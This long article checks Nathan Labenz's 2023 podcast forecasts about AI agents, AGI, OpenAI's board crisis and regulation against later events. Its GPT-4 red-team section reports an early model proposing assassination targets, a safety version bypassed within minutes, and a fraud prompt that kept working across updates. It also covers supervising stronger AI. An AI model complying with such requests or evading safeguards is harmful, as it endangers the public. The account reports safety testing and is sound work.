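# Nathan Labenz's AI forecasts on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, checked against later events

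## Who is Nathan Labenz, and what kind of forecasts did he make?

Nathan Labenz is a technology entrepreneur from Detroit who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast where he interviews AI researchers and company founders. In late November 2023 he gave a long interview to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career advice and a podcast about large global problems. He discussed what AI systems could do and where they were heading, the conduct of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the increasingly hostile public debate over AI. Ten days earlier, OpenAI's board had fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

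Rob Wiblin, head of research at 80,000 Hours, recorded the conversation with Labenz on 27 November 2023, with more planned for the next day. He released it as episode 176 on 22 December 2023 and episode 177 on 24 January 2024. The two episodes last about six and a half hours, including an hour extracted from Labenz's own show. Any check of the forecasts has to start from the recording date, because Labenz could not have known about events in December 2023 and January 2024 that many listeners already knew about.

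### From video adverts to "AI scouting"

Labenz studied chemistry at Harvard and founded several technology products before settling on Waymark, which turns text into video adverts for small businesses. He had followed AI as a theoretical subject for about 15 years, since reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's early essays on it. He thought then that, as with asteroids, probably nothing would happen but somebody should be watching. At Waymark he kept looking for AI that could write usable copy, but for a decade nothing worked. In late 2021 his team fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on their own examples) and got first drafts of scripts that he described as poor but better than a blank page. In 2022 he stepped down as chief executive to lead the company's AI research. He once cancelled board meetings and invited the directors to an introductory AI course instead.

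An advert needs a script, pictures and a voice, so Labenz had to compare language, vision and speech models from every supplier. He came to call this "AI scouting", which means finding out what the systems can and cannot do, with no theory to defend. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan on The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, he describes the same path to his own listeners, from running a startup to building AI applications to studying AI in general. That experience is good preparation for judging products, but it also made him a customer of OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website. He admitted that he had kept quiet about one failing of GPT-4 partly to protect that relationship.

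### The GPT-4 red team

Labenz used GPT-4 months before the public did, and much of his thinking draws on that experience. The story below is his own account, which he told in full on his podcast on 22 November 2023 without naming anyone else.

In the autumn of 2022 OpenAI gave Waymark early access to an unnamed new model because Waymark had a record of giving useful feedback. Within days Labenz preferred the model to Google, and for some questions he preferred it to seeing a doctor. When OpenAI staff interviewed him as a customer, they asked whether the model might be useful in knowledge work. He thought they had badly underestimated it and asked to join any safety review they had. They invited him to join the red team, which looked for dangerous or unwanted behaviour in the model before release. He worked on nothing else for two months. The group was small and not very active, and few of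 its members seemed to know how to get good results from a language model. One reported no improvement over GPT-3. For a while Labenz wrote about half the posts in the group's channel.

OpenAI had trained this early version with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. At that stage the ratings rewarded only helpfulness. Labenz explained that such training doesn't separate good requests from bad ones, because any answer that satisfies the user scores well. The model would do anything he asked. When he played an extremist who wanted to slow AI down, the model ended up proposing assassinations and naming targets. He concluded that making a model powerful, or even helpful, does nothing to make it harmless, and that harmlessness has to be engineered separately.

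OpenAI then gave the testers a "Safety" version and told them to expect it to refuse unsafe requests. It refused the most blunt ones, but Labenz got around it within minutes, using changes that took no special skill. Staff replied that they could not reproduce the problem. He did not think GPT-4 was strong enough to cause a catastrophe, but he worried about the model after it. Staff assured him that they had a plan for that but would not tell him anything about it.

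Labenz consulted a few well-placed friends, who advised him to approach a member of OpenAI's board. The board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Labenz urged them to try the model and to ask whether the company's safeguards were keeping up. Soon afterwards, the red team's organisers removed him from the programme for talking to outsiders, after another tester reported him. The board member later wrote that Labenz had been guilty of "indiscretions" and that the matter would be handled internally.

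His opinion of OpenAI then improved greatly. The company launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and when Labenz ran his old test prompts on it, he found safeguards that were far from perfect but much better than those he had seen. Altman began to speak openly about the worst case. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI more capable than humans, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. OpenAI also joined other developers in making commitments to the White House that included independent testing before release. By August Labenz was telling Wiblin that he could hardly imagine a much better "game board". He now thought he had seen an early and narrow slice of the company's work. His remaining complaint was that a fraud prompt he had reported as a tester kept working through successive updates of GPT-4,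 and the November 2023 version refused only its crudest form.

Outside sources support the outline of this story. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2023) reported that OpenAI had hand-picked experts to probe the model in the months before its release. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who was also on the red team, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that such testing had to go further. By May 2023, Labenz was discussing his work as a tester in the Future of Life Institute's *Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution, Red Teaming GPT-4, and Potential Dangers* (2023). But we have only his word for the meeting with the board member and the dismissal, and he warned that he had gone over that meeting so often that his memory of it might be off. His account is somewhat more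 credible because he openly revised his first judgement, saying that he had feared negligence but no longer saw it.

### The ideas behind the forecasts

Labenz called GPT-4 "human-level but not human-like". It did most tasks better than the average person and came close to experts on routine work, such as medical or legal questions with an established answer. Yet it was easy to trick in ways that would not fool a person, and it almost never had a "eureka moment", his term for an insight or discovery that no human had reached. Because its abilities were so uneven, anyone could find GPT-4 examples to support their argument. The phrase had appeared before November, as a chapter heading in an earlier episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*.

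That was apparently an early name for the "sweet spot", a level at which models are useful enough to be worth a great deal of money but still too weak to be very dangerous. Labenz thought GPT-4 was at that level and wanted the industry to stay there for a while. By GPT-5, he said, "all bets are off". He was most troubled by OpenAI's stated goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI that does most economically valuable work better than humans. Labenz quoted the definition loosely, once as better than "most humans", which is a much lower standard.

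Labenz called himself an "adoption accelerationist and a hyperscaling pauser". He wanted people to take up existing AI as fast as possible, but developers to be slow to train much larger models. For example, he wanted patients to be able to get second opinions from GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and cities to trim the trees that hide stop signs from self-driving cars. In the same interview, he asked OpenAI to reconsider pursuing AGI at all. He agreed only partly with effective accelerationism (e/acc), a loose movement that wants to develop and deploy technology, especially AI, faster. Wiblin, introducing the second episode for 80,000 Hours, noted that the label can mean anything from a Twitter meme to excitement about AI displacing human beings. Labenz shared the movement's impatience to use AI in driving and medicine, but not its confidence about systems that outperform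 people at everything.

Labenz thought AI progresses by crossing many small thresholds. In his view, a model either can or cannot do a given task, and many such changes together look like smooth general progress. He thought some thresholds were worth watching closely: AI that deceives its own user, AI that has its own goals, and AI that makes scientific discoveries. He expected autonomy to grow more continuously, because AI agents (systems that carry out a task step by step on their own) could already make plans and recover from errors, though not very well.

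Labenz also preferred describing the present to predicting the future. He didn't object to forecasting, but he thought most people's picture of AI was so out of date that what they thought was still to come had already happened. Much of what sounds like prediction in the interview therefore describes AI as it was in November 2023, and shouldn't be credited to him as a forecast. For instance, he described GPT-4 directing laboratory equipment to synthesise aspirin, and a browser agent passing California's online driving test.

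### How to check statements like these

Labenz gave almost no probabilities and very few dates, so most of his forecasts can't be scored in the usual way, by comparing stated probabilities with outcomes. He came closest to giving a number with a deadline when he discussed the White House executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report the very largest training runs. He guessed that maybe ten companies, or fewer, would reach that size in the next year or two. He also thought AGI was no more than three breakthroughs away, but he never said what would count as a breakthrough. His statements therefore have to be sorted by what could show them to be wrong.

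Some of Labenz's forecasts are directional. For example, he expected web agents, which carry out tasks on websites, to improve dramatically once they could look at screenshots instead of reading a page's bloated code. We can check both whether they improved and whether screenshots were the reason, since a forecaster can be right by luck. A prediction with no deadline can never quite fail, so we use December 2026, three years after the recording. We also give less credit to a prediction that anyone following the field at the time would have made.

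He also gave conditional warnings. He argued that if everybody had unrestricted access to far more powerful models, misuse alone would make the situation untenable. Nobody can score a warning like this until its condition comes true. "All bets are off" is a refusal to predict, so it cannot be false, and one can only judge whether the caution was reasonable.

Labenz also interpreted past events. For example, he offered a theory of why OpenAI's board acted, and he thought the company's calls for regulation were sincere. Later documents and testimony can support or contradict these interpretations. Labenz labelled the board theory as speculation, so it should count less, for or against him, than the claims he made without qualification.

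His judgements of character are the hardest to test. He thought that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took the dangers of AI seriously, and that Altman's public statements were a good guide to what was coming. Outsiders can't observe sincerity, so the test has to be what the leaders did, especially when keeping a promise meant giving something up. He also hoped that these leaders would show restraint when it mattered, but that should not be counted as a prediction.

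In six and a half hours of conversation, anyone will say something that fits almost any outcome. Labenz's point about picking GPT-4 examples to suit an argument also applies to his own remarks. The best protection is to decide what each statement meant before looking at what happened.

For example, Labenz said in the second episode that "the AI doctor is not far off". He had just described Med-PaLM 2, a Google model that answers medical questions. Doctors preferred its answers to those of other doctors on eight of nine measures. He had also cited a Harvard Medical School study in which GPT-4V beat human respondents on difficult image cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, except in radiology, where it matched them.

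The remark could mean that AI would soon answer medical questions as well as doctors do. On the test results he cited, however, it already did, and then the sentence predicts nothing. To make it a forecast, a hit has to require a comparison with practising doctors on real patients' complaints, using a system that ordinary people can get. (Google had given Med-PaLM 2 only to selected partners.)

It could instead mean that AI would soon do work the law reserves for doctors, including prescribing. On that reading, the forecast would be a hit only if some government let an AI system prescribe to real patients without a doctor approving each prescription. It would be a partial hit if the scheme covered only repeat prescriptions in one place, and a miss if the software only drafted prescriptions for a doctor to sign.

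Labenz probably meant that AI would answer questions, not prescribe. Moments earlier, he had said that one likely arrangement, perhaps the best one could hope for, was for AI to answer people's questions while human doctors reviewed and approved any treatment. His forecast can therefore be right even if doctors still do all the prescribing three years later, though it was too cautious if an AI system has begun to prescribe by itself.

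## Were his predictions about AI agents and other capabilities right?

### Web agents

Labenz's most specific prediction was that web agents would improve dramatically once they could look at a page. In November 2023 most of them read its HTML, the code that defines what a browser displays. Designers build pages for people to see, and the underlying code had come to contain so much extra material that agents struggled to find the few items that mattered. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that filling GPT-4 Turbo's context window (all the text it could take in at once) cost over a dollar per call, which is too much to spend on deciding on one mouse click. GPT-4V could take 12 images for a cent. He expected costs to fall by "a couple orders of magnitude", and agents to complete tasks they had previously failed at, such as booking a flight.

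His price of 12 images for a cent applied only to low-resolution images, which blur most of the small text on a web page. At OpenAI's prices that month, a detailed image cost about three-quarters of a cent. That is still more than 100 times cheaper than a full context window, so his estimate of the saving was right.

The first test results went against his prediction. OSWorld, the best-known test of such agents, sets tasks on a real desktop computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, and then checks whether the computer ended up in the right state. When researchers released it in April 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks. The best AI system, GPT-4 reading a text description of the screen, completed about 12%. GPT-4V, working from screenshots alone, completed about 5%, so cheap vision was not enough by itself to make agents competent.

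Scores rose once companies trained models specifically to operate computers. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that worked from screenshots and scored about 15%. OpenAI's Operator, which did tasks in a web browser, reached 38% in January 2025. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 83.4% by September 2026, well above the human score.

Researchers have since built a harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its tasks take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original, and most require carrying information between two or more applications or services. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its new model scored 72.6% on this version and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI's examples of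 everyday errands include searching for a flat and arranging an appointment at the DMV, the American driver-licensing office.

Two months earlier, in July, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) reported a best completion rate of only 20.6% on the same benchmark and concluded that for now it was easier to do the work oneself. Steelman counted only tasks finished in full, while OpenAI's score may include partial credit, so the two numbers don't show that performance more than tripled over the summer.

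Dong broke more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to see where agents still fail, and on this measure Claude Opus 5 dropped to 75.7%. Models clicked in the wrong place or took actions unrelated to the subgoal. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. About 15% of those verdicts were wrong, because the scoring program had rejected a valid solution or the task was broken. In the genuine failures, bad planning and not checking the result were more common than trouble carrying out an action or finding the right thing on the screen.

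Labenz thought agents were stuck because they could not read the page properly. Qian's result shows that this problem has shrunk and that better vision would not fix most of the remaining errors. Steelman went further and argued that agents mostly avoid the visual interface and use huge amounts of computing on ways around clicking. It also pointed out that the older benchmarks, on which companies had boasted of completion rates up to 97.4%, mostly offered clean text versions of each screen. If so, some of the early progress depended little on reading screenshots.

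The prediction was right about the direction and partly right about the reason. Vision was necessary for the products that followed, but they also needed specific training and took well over a year to work tolerably. Others expected vision to help too. MultiOn, whose browser agent had passed California's online driving test, had already added it when Labenz spoke. He deserves some credit for noticing a more mundane obstacle: agents often could not log in to anything. MultiOn got around this by running inside users' own browsers, where they were already logged in.

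### GPT-4V as "the next ChatGPT"

Wiblin also asked what product might next wow the general public as ChatGPT had. Labenz said there was "a good chance" it would be GPT-4V, though it probably needed one more round of improvement. This was a miss, as image understanding became a useful feature of ChatGPT but did not wow the public. The closest thing to a repeat of ChatGPT's debut came in March 2025, when users flooded social media with pictures that ChatGPT had drawn in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. That craze was about generating images, which GPT-4V could not do because it only interpreted them.

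He was more accurate about how developers would use image understanding. At Waymark, GPT-4V largely solved the problem of choosing suitable pictures from a customer's collection. He also thought that processing images had become cheap enough for software to watch a screen or a camera continuously, instead of waiting for somebody to type. Computer-use products depend on this ability to interpret one screenshot after another. But he was asked about the public, so his answer should be scored as a prediction about the public.

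### Q* and the number of breakthroughs left

In the first episode for 80,000 Hours, Labenz called GPT-4 a "basecamp" for the final push to AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. He said one more breakthrough might be enough and that it was very hard to imagine needing more than three. About an hour later he said he would be surprised by more than two. The two estimates are consistent, because by then he was counting a rumoured OpenAI advance called Q* as a breakthrough already made.

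Journalists had first reported on Q* only days before, and nobody outside OpenAI knew what it was. Labenz repeated a popular guess that it combined a language model with a structured search, so that the system could explore different branches of a decision and pick the best. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. In September, OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning models", which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The model's answers improved as it spent more computing on that reasoning.

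The guess was about half right. A reasoning model tries an approach and switches to another when the first fails, which is a kind of exploration. But OpenAI described a single model writing one continuous line of reasoning, with no separate program searching a tree of options. Labenz made clear that he was repeating other people's speculation, so he deserves little credit or blame for the guess.

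There has arguably been either one breakthrough since then or none. Reasoning models could count as one, but OpenAI made them by combining reinforcement learning and language models, which both existed in 2023. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, credits progress to four things: training on more data, reinforcement learning, more computing power when answering, and better software around the model to make it an agent. All four kept working, and all four extended something people had already tried.

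GPT-6 Astra makes the count even harder, because accounts differ on whether its architecture is a new kind or a modest adjustment. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026), the show notes for Labenz's own programme, cites a press report from just before the launch that the model used "recurrent depth", which means passing information through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

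Labenz's other remarks also don't fit well with expecting a particular number of big discoveries. He saw progress as many small thresholds, and he said in the second episode that language models were heading for superhuman ability "even with no further breakthroughs", for instance if developers trained them on large amounts of DNA and protein data.

The point at which AI counts as AGI is also unsettled. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI considered the model the likely onset of AGI, by the company's own definition. If OpenAI is right, Labenz's limit of three looks sound. But two months later the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, some of its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of them met the standard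 Epoch expects of an employee. One employer's tasks can't settle whether AI already does most valuable work better than people, but the results are some evidence against it.

The number three therefore can't be scored, but the belief behind it can be, at least roughly. Labenz thought that little progress remained between GPT-4 and AGI. Less than three years after he said so, the leading developer was announcing that AGI had arrived, and the serious dispute was over whether the announcement was premature. That fits his view much better than the view that AGI was many decades away.

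### Discoveries by AI

Labenz's phrase "no eureka moments" described AI in 2023, and he was already qualifying it during the interview. He knew of insights from narrow systems, such as a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, but general models had produced nothing similar. He then told Wiblin about *Eureka*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA that used GPT-4 to help train a simulated robot hand to twirl a pen. A hand that learns by trial and error needs a scoring rule that rewards it for getting slightly closer, since at first it never succeeds. GPT-4 wrote better scoring rules than human experts did. Labenz said he now had to say "precious few" eureka moments instead of none.

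He made no forecast of when that would change, but he did say that discoveries by AI would "totally change the game".

AI crossed this threshold in mathematics. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which used language models to write and improve programs. It made a small but real discovery, a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. He also writes that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

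Hardly anyone predicted this. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be very different from having new insights. Labenz drew the same distinction in 2023. He was right that it applied to GPT-4, and sensible not to claim that it would last.

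It is less clear whether the discoveries have mattered as much as Labenz said they would outside mathematics. Todd noted in October 2026 that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Labenz's own example of something GPT-4 could not do was propose a good hypothesis for a new cancer drug, and we can't tell from a proof about fluid flow whether AI can do that. Still, he picked the right threshold to watch, and for mathematicians at least, crossing it mattered about as much as he said.

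### Medicine, robots and self-driving cars

These three predictions are vaguer. For example, an "AI doctor" can be one that answers questions or one that prescribes. Labenz said a shortage of training data had held robots back and that researchers were starting to fix it. Google's robots could already take a spoken instruction, plan the steps and pick an object up again after somebody knocked it out of their grip.

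Labenz had better data to support his case for self-driving cars. Waymo, Google's sister company, and the insurer Swiss Re had compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles with nobody at the wheel, the cars had caused no injury claims, while human drivers would have caused about four. Labenz allowed that the statistics might be flattering but still judged the cars about as safe as human drivers. He expected China to adopt them faster than America because China would adapt its roads to suit them, while America seemed unwilling to.

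| | What he said in 2023 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The AI doctor is "not far off" | In a 2025 study of 500 urgent-care visits by the US company Doctronic, its system's treatment plans agreed with the doctors' in 99.2% of cases. In January 2026 Utah started a scheme for it to renew some repeat prescriptions, with doctors checking the first ones | Right on answering questions; a partial hit on prescribing |
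| Robots | "Not that far", though factory work would probably be tough | The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who tested a robot dog in 2026, told The Cognitive Revolution that consumer models were effectively remote-controlled toys. Companies were showing robots doing unfamiliar tasks, but outsiders could not test how many tasks worked | Too vague to score |
| Self-driving: safety | Roughly as safe as human drivers, or safer | By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a driver, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had | Right |
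| Self-driving: China | China will probably beat the US | Baidu, the Chinese leader, reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo had reported that number in April | Not borne out by late 2025 |

Labenz's prediction about China also gave too much weight to the will to change the roads, since Waymo grew without waiting for American cities to improve their streets. His claims about safety were better supported, but they mostly reported results that Waymo had already published.

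### How others did, and what Labenz thinks now

Other forecasters' records help show how much credit Labenz deserves for expecting rapid progress. Todd compared predictions by several groups with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a listener who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, was among the most accurate, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described.

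Getting the numbers right was hard even for Todd, who expected a lot from AI. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It passed that within months and reached 94% by September 2026. He had not been sure that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread low scores. When progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so an AI with a very low score may be only a few steps from a high one.

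Labenz's instincts compare well with this. He spoke more than a year before most of the forecasts that Todd scored, and his main errors did not include the common one of expecting too little. But Todd's predictions had numbers and dates attached, so they could be proved wrong. Labenz said that agents would get much better and that AGI was a few discoveries away, which would have looked right under a wide range of outcomes. He came closest to giving a timetable when he mentioned an old chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but he did not commit to it. The chart put AI at about human level around the time of the interview and at what Labenz called "all of human-level" some ten years later.

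He was no more precise about dates on his programme in early September 2026, the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He had read OpenAI's safety report on the model but had not been able to use the model itself. The day after the launch he said he was "reluctantly" moving towards the view that it might be time for "some form of a pause". In 2023 he had thought it would make a lot of sense to take at least a couple of extra years before building AGI. By 2026 he was proposing that companies agree to limit how much computation a model may do before it puts any of its reasoning into words.

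## Was his account of OpenAI borne out?

### The firing of Sam Altman

The only reason OpenAI's board gave for firing Altman on 17 November 2023 was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ten days later Labenz offered 80,000 Hours a speculative theory that two or three directors had wanted a different chief executive for some time. He thought Altman had probably not lied to them outright, but that several small incidents had left them unsure whether they could trust him with decisions about a dangerous technology. In this theory, Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director, then came round to their view. His support turned a three-three split into a four-two majority, and the others acted at once in case he changed his mind. Labenz thought a recent research advance, the rumoured Q*, had probably alarmed Sutskever.

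Labenz drew on a 2022 meeting with a director, which suggested to him that Altman had not made clear to the board how important GPT-4 was. When Wiblin released the episode a month after recording it, he warned that newer reporting was in some tension with this theory. Nearly everyone involved insisted that they had not quarrelled over a specific safety or strategy question. Wiblin thought they might still have disagreed about whether Altman approached the work with enough seriousness or integrity.

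OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing, and in March 2024 it published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The lawyers found that the board had fired Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not over product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that his conduct did not require his removal.

Helen Toner, a director who had voted to fire him, gave a harsher account on a podcast in May 2024, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes one such case. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later discovered that it had approved only one.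 Labenz met his ill-informed director at around the same time, so his anecdote was better evidence of the board's lack of information than he could have known.

More evidence came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose, and his lawyers tried to show that Altman was dishonest. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the firing and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Her account is very close to what Labenz had guessed.

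Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Tasha McCauley, another former director, accused him of dishonesty about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, according to trial coverage republished by Sarkari Forms. Labenz had mentioned that launch in passing, wondering whether OpenAI's rush to release the model as an unfinished preview in time for a conference might help explain the board's action.

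Labenz was wrong that Sutskever turned against Altman suddenly. In Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever confirms that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He had written the board a 52-page document alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". In an earlier deposition, he had said he was waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman, and three directors left during 2023. Toner testified that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision, so he helped start the effort rather than just joining it last. Sutskever attributed his vote to Altman's conduct, not to a research advance.

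Altman denied the central charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, and he blamed misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it made no finding on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, the Daily Journal reported. But Sutskever, who testified against Altman, had little reason to damage the company because he still held shares in it worth about $7 billion.

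Labenz was therefore right about the main cause and the votes but wrong about the trigger. Wiblin's suggestion has held up well. The directors may not have disagreed with Altman about how safe a particular model was, but several of their examples of his dishonesty concerned safety checks.

### The Superalignment team and its 20%

Labenz thought the share of computing power that OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team might be worth as much as $100 million. He also liked that the team had set itself a four-year deadline, because outsiders could hold OpenAI to it. He told Wiblin that he was eager to see the team's first result.

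OpenAI published "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" in December 2023. The researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise an AI smarter than themselves, and used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as good as GPT-2, which was by then four years old. On language tasks, GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model and reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5, but fell short of its own full ability. The result was promising, but it did not show how to control a real system whose work people could not check.

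The team lasted five more months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led it together, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received its 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

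Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In August 2024 he said the company was committed to using at least 20% of its computing power for safety work "across the entire company". This was weaker than the original promise, which was for research on controlling superhuman AI, because safety work across a company can include filtering abusive chats. The original promise was also easier to keep than it sounded. It covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's supply grew so fast afterwards that this would soon have been a small part of the total.

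OpenAI closed two more teams with related jobs. In October 2024 it closed one that studied whether the company and the world were ready for AGI, and in February 2026 it closed one meant to keep the company to its mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the first, told the jury in Musk's case why she left. "It would be difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work," she said, according to the Piedmont Exedra. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that Musk's AI company probably handled safety worse. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* notes that OpenAI still publishes tests of its models and its framework for judging their risks. OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026, but it would not comment on its current approach to keeping AGI under control.

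Labenz reported the promise without exaggerating it, but he was wrong to count it as evidence that OpenAI was serious before the company had given anything up to keep it. When the team needed chips that OpenAI also wanted for its products, the company seems to have put the products first.

### Regulation and China

In late 2023 many technology founders accused OpenAI of attempting "regulatory capture" by seeking safety rules so demanding that only large companies could meet them. Labenz thought the charge wasn't credible. The accusers believed free, open models would soon catch up with OpenAI, and only the law could protect it. Labenz pointed out that GPT-4 had finished training 15 months earlier and still led by seven or eight points on a standard university-level exam for AI. Meanwhile OpenAI's annual revenue had risen from about $30 million to a rate of $1.5 billion. He concluded that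 a company so far ahead did not need government protection, and that people should take its calls for regulation at face value.

This argument is incomplete, because a company that is ahead may also want rules that keep it ahead. There was already some evidence against taking OpenAI at its word. Time magazine had reported in June 2023 that the company was lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI law while its chief executive toured the world calling for regulation.

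OpenAI's later positions fit neither side of this argument. Labenz had praised the company for asking governments to regulate only the largest training runs, such as those above the 10^26 calculations named in the White House executive order. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that used the same threshold and covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, saying that the federal government should set such rules. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily. Altman had asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models, but in May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

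Labenz was right to reject the theory that OpenAI wanted strict rules in order to shut out its rivals, because a company with that aim would hardly have fought them. But he was wrong to expect OpenAI to support binding rules for itself when somebody proposed them.

Labenz also gave Altman credit for refusing to say that America had to race because China would build AGI anyway. Altman had said he had no idea what China would do. Labenz admired this because the China argument "could easily be used as cover" for whatever OpenAI wanted. In July 2024, Altman argued in the Washington Post that either democracies or authoritarian governments would control the future of AI, with no third option. OpenAI went further in its March 2025 proposals, warning that the race with China would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted work and American ones could not. The company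 was citing China to support a commercial request, which was the kind of use Labenz had feared.

By July 2026 Altman's tone had changed again. He told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the "need to pace it as the models get more capable". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he also said that OpenAI had helped to word Pacing the Frontier, a petition in which AI company employees ask Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. This is closer to what Labenz heard in 2023, though OpenAI has so far supported only the ability to slow down, which is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

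### Could 5% of the staff stop OpenAI?

After the firing, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board backed down. Labenz concluded that the board could no longer restrain the company and that the employees were now "the last check". He thought one or two dissenters might not be enough. But if 5% of the staff, about 35 people, said publicly that something was badly wrong and were willing to give up their jobs and shares, he expected the world to listen and perhaps governments to step in. Wiblin was less sure, because most engineers might decide that such questions were not part of their job.

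Far fewer than 35 people tried this at first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. The news site Vox revealed the agreements the following month, and Altman apologised and released former employees from them. In June, 13 people published an open letter calling for protection for AI workers who raise concerns. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. These efforts led to worldwide coverage and better contracts, but OpenAI did not change what it was building.

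Former employees also fought OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Twelve of them filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, and in May 2025 the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, from The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz called this "a clear win" for the twelve and said it showed that outside pressure worked. He was surprised that other critics suspected a trick.

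The former employees probably deserve only part of the credit, because OpenAI said it had decided after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the legal power to challenge the plan. The critics' suspicion was also reasonable. The conversion, completed in October 2025, left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors, but nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the nonprofit was unlikely to stand up to the business.

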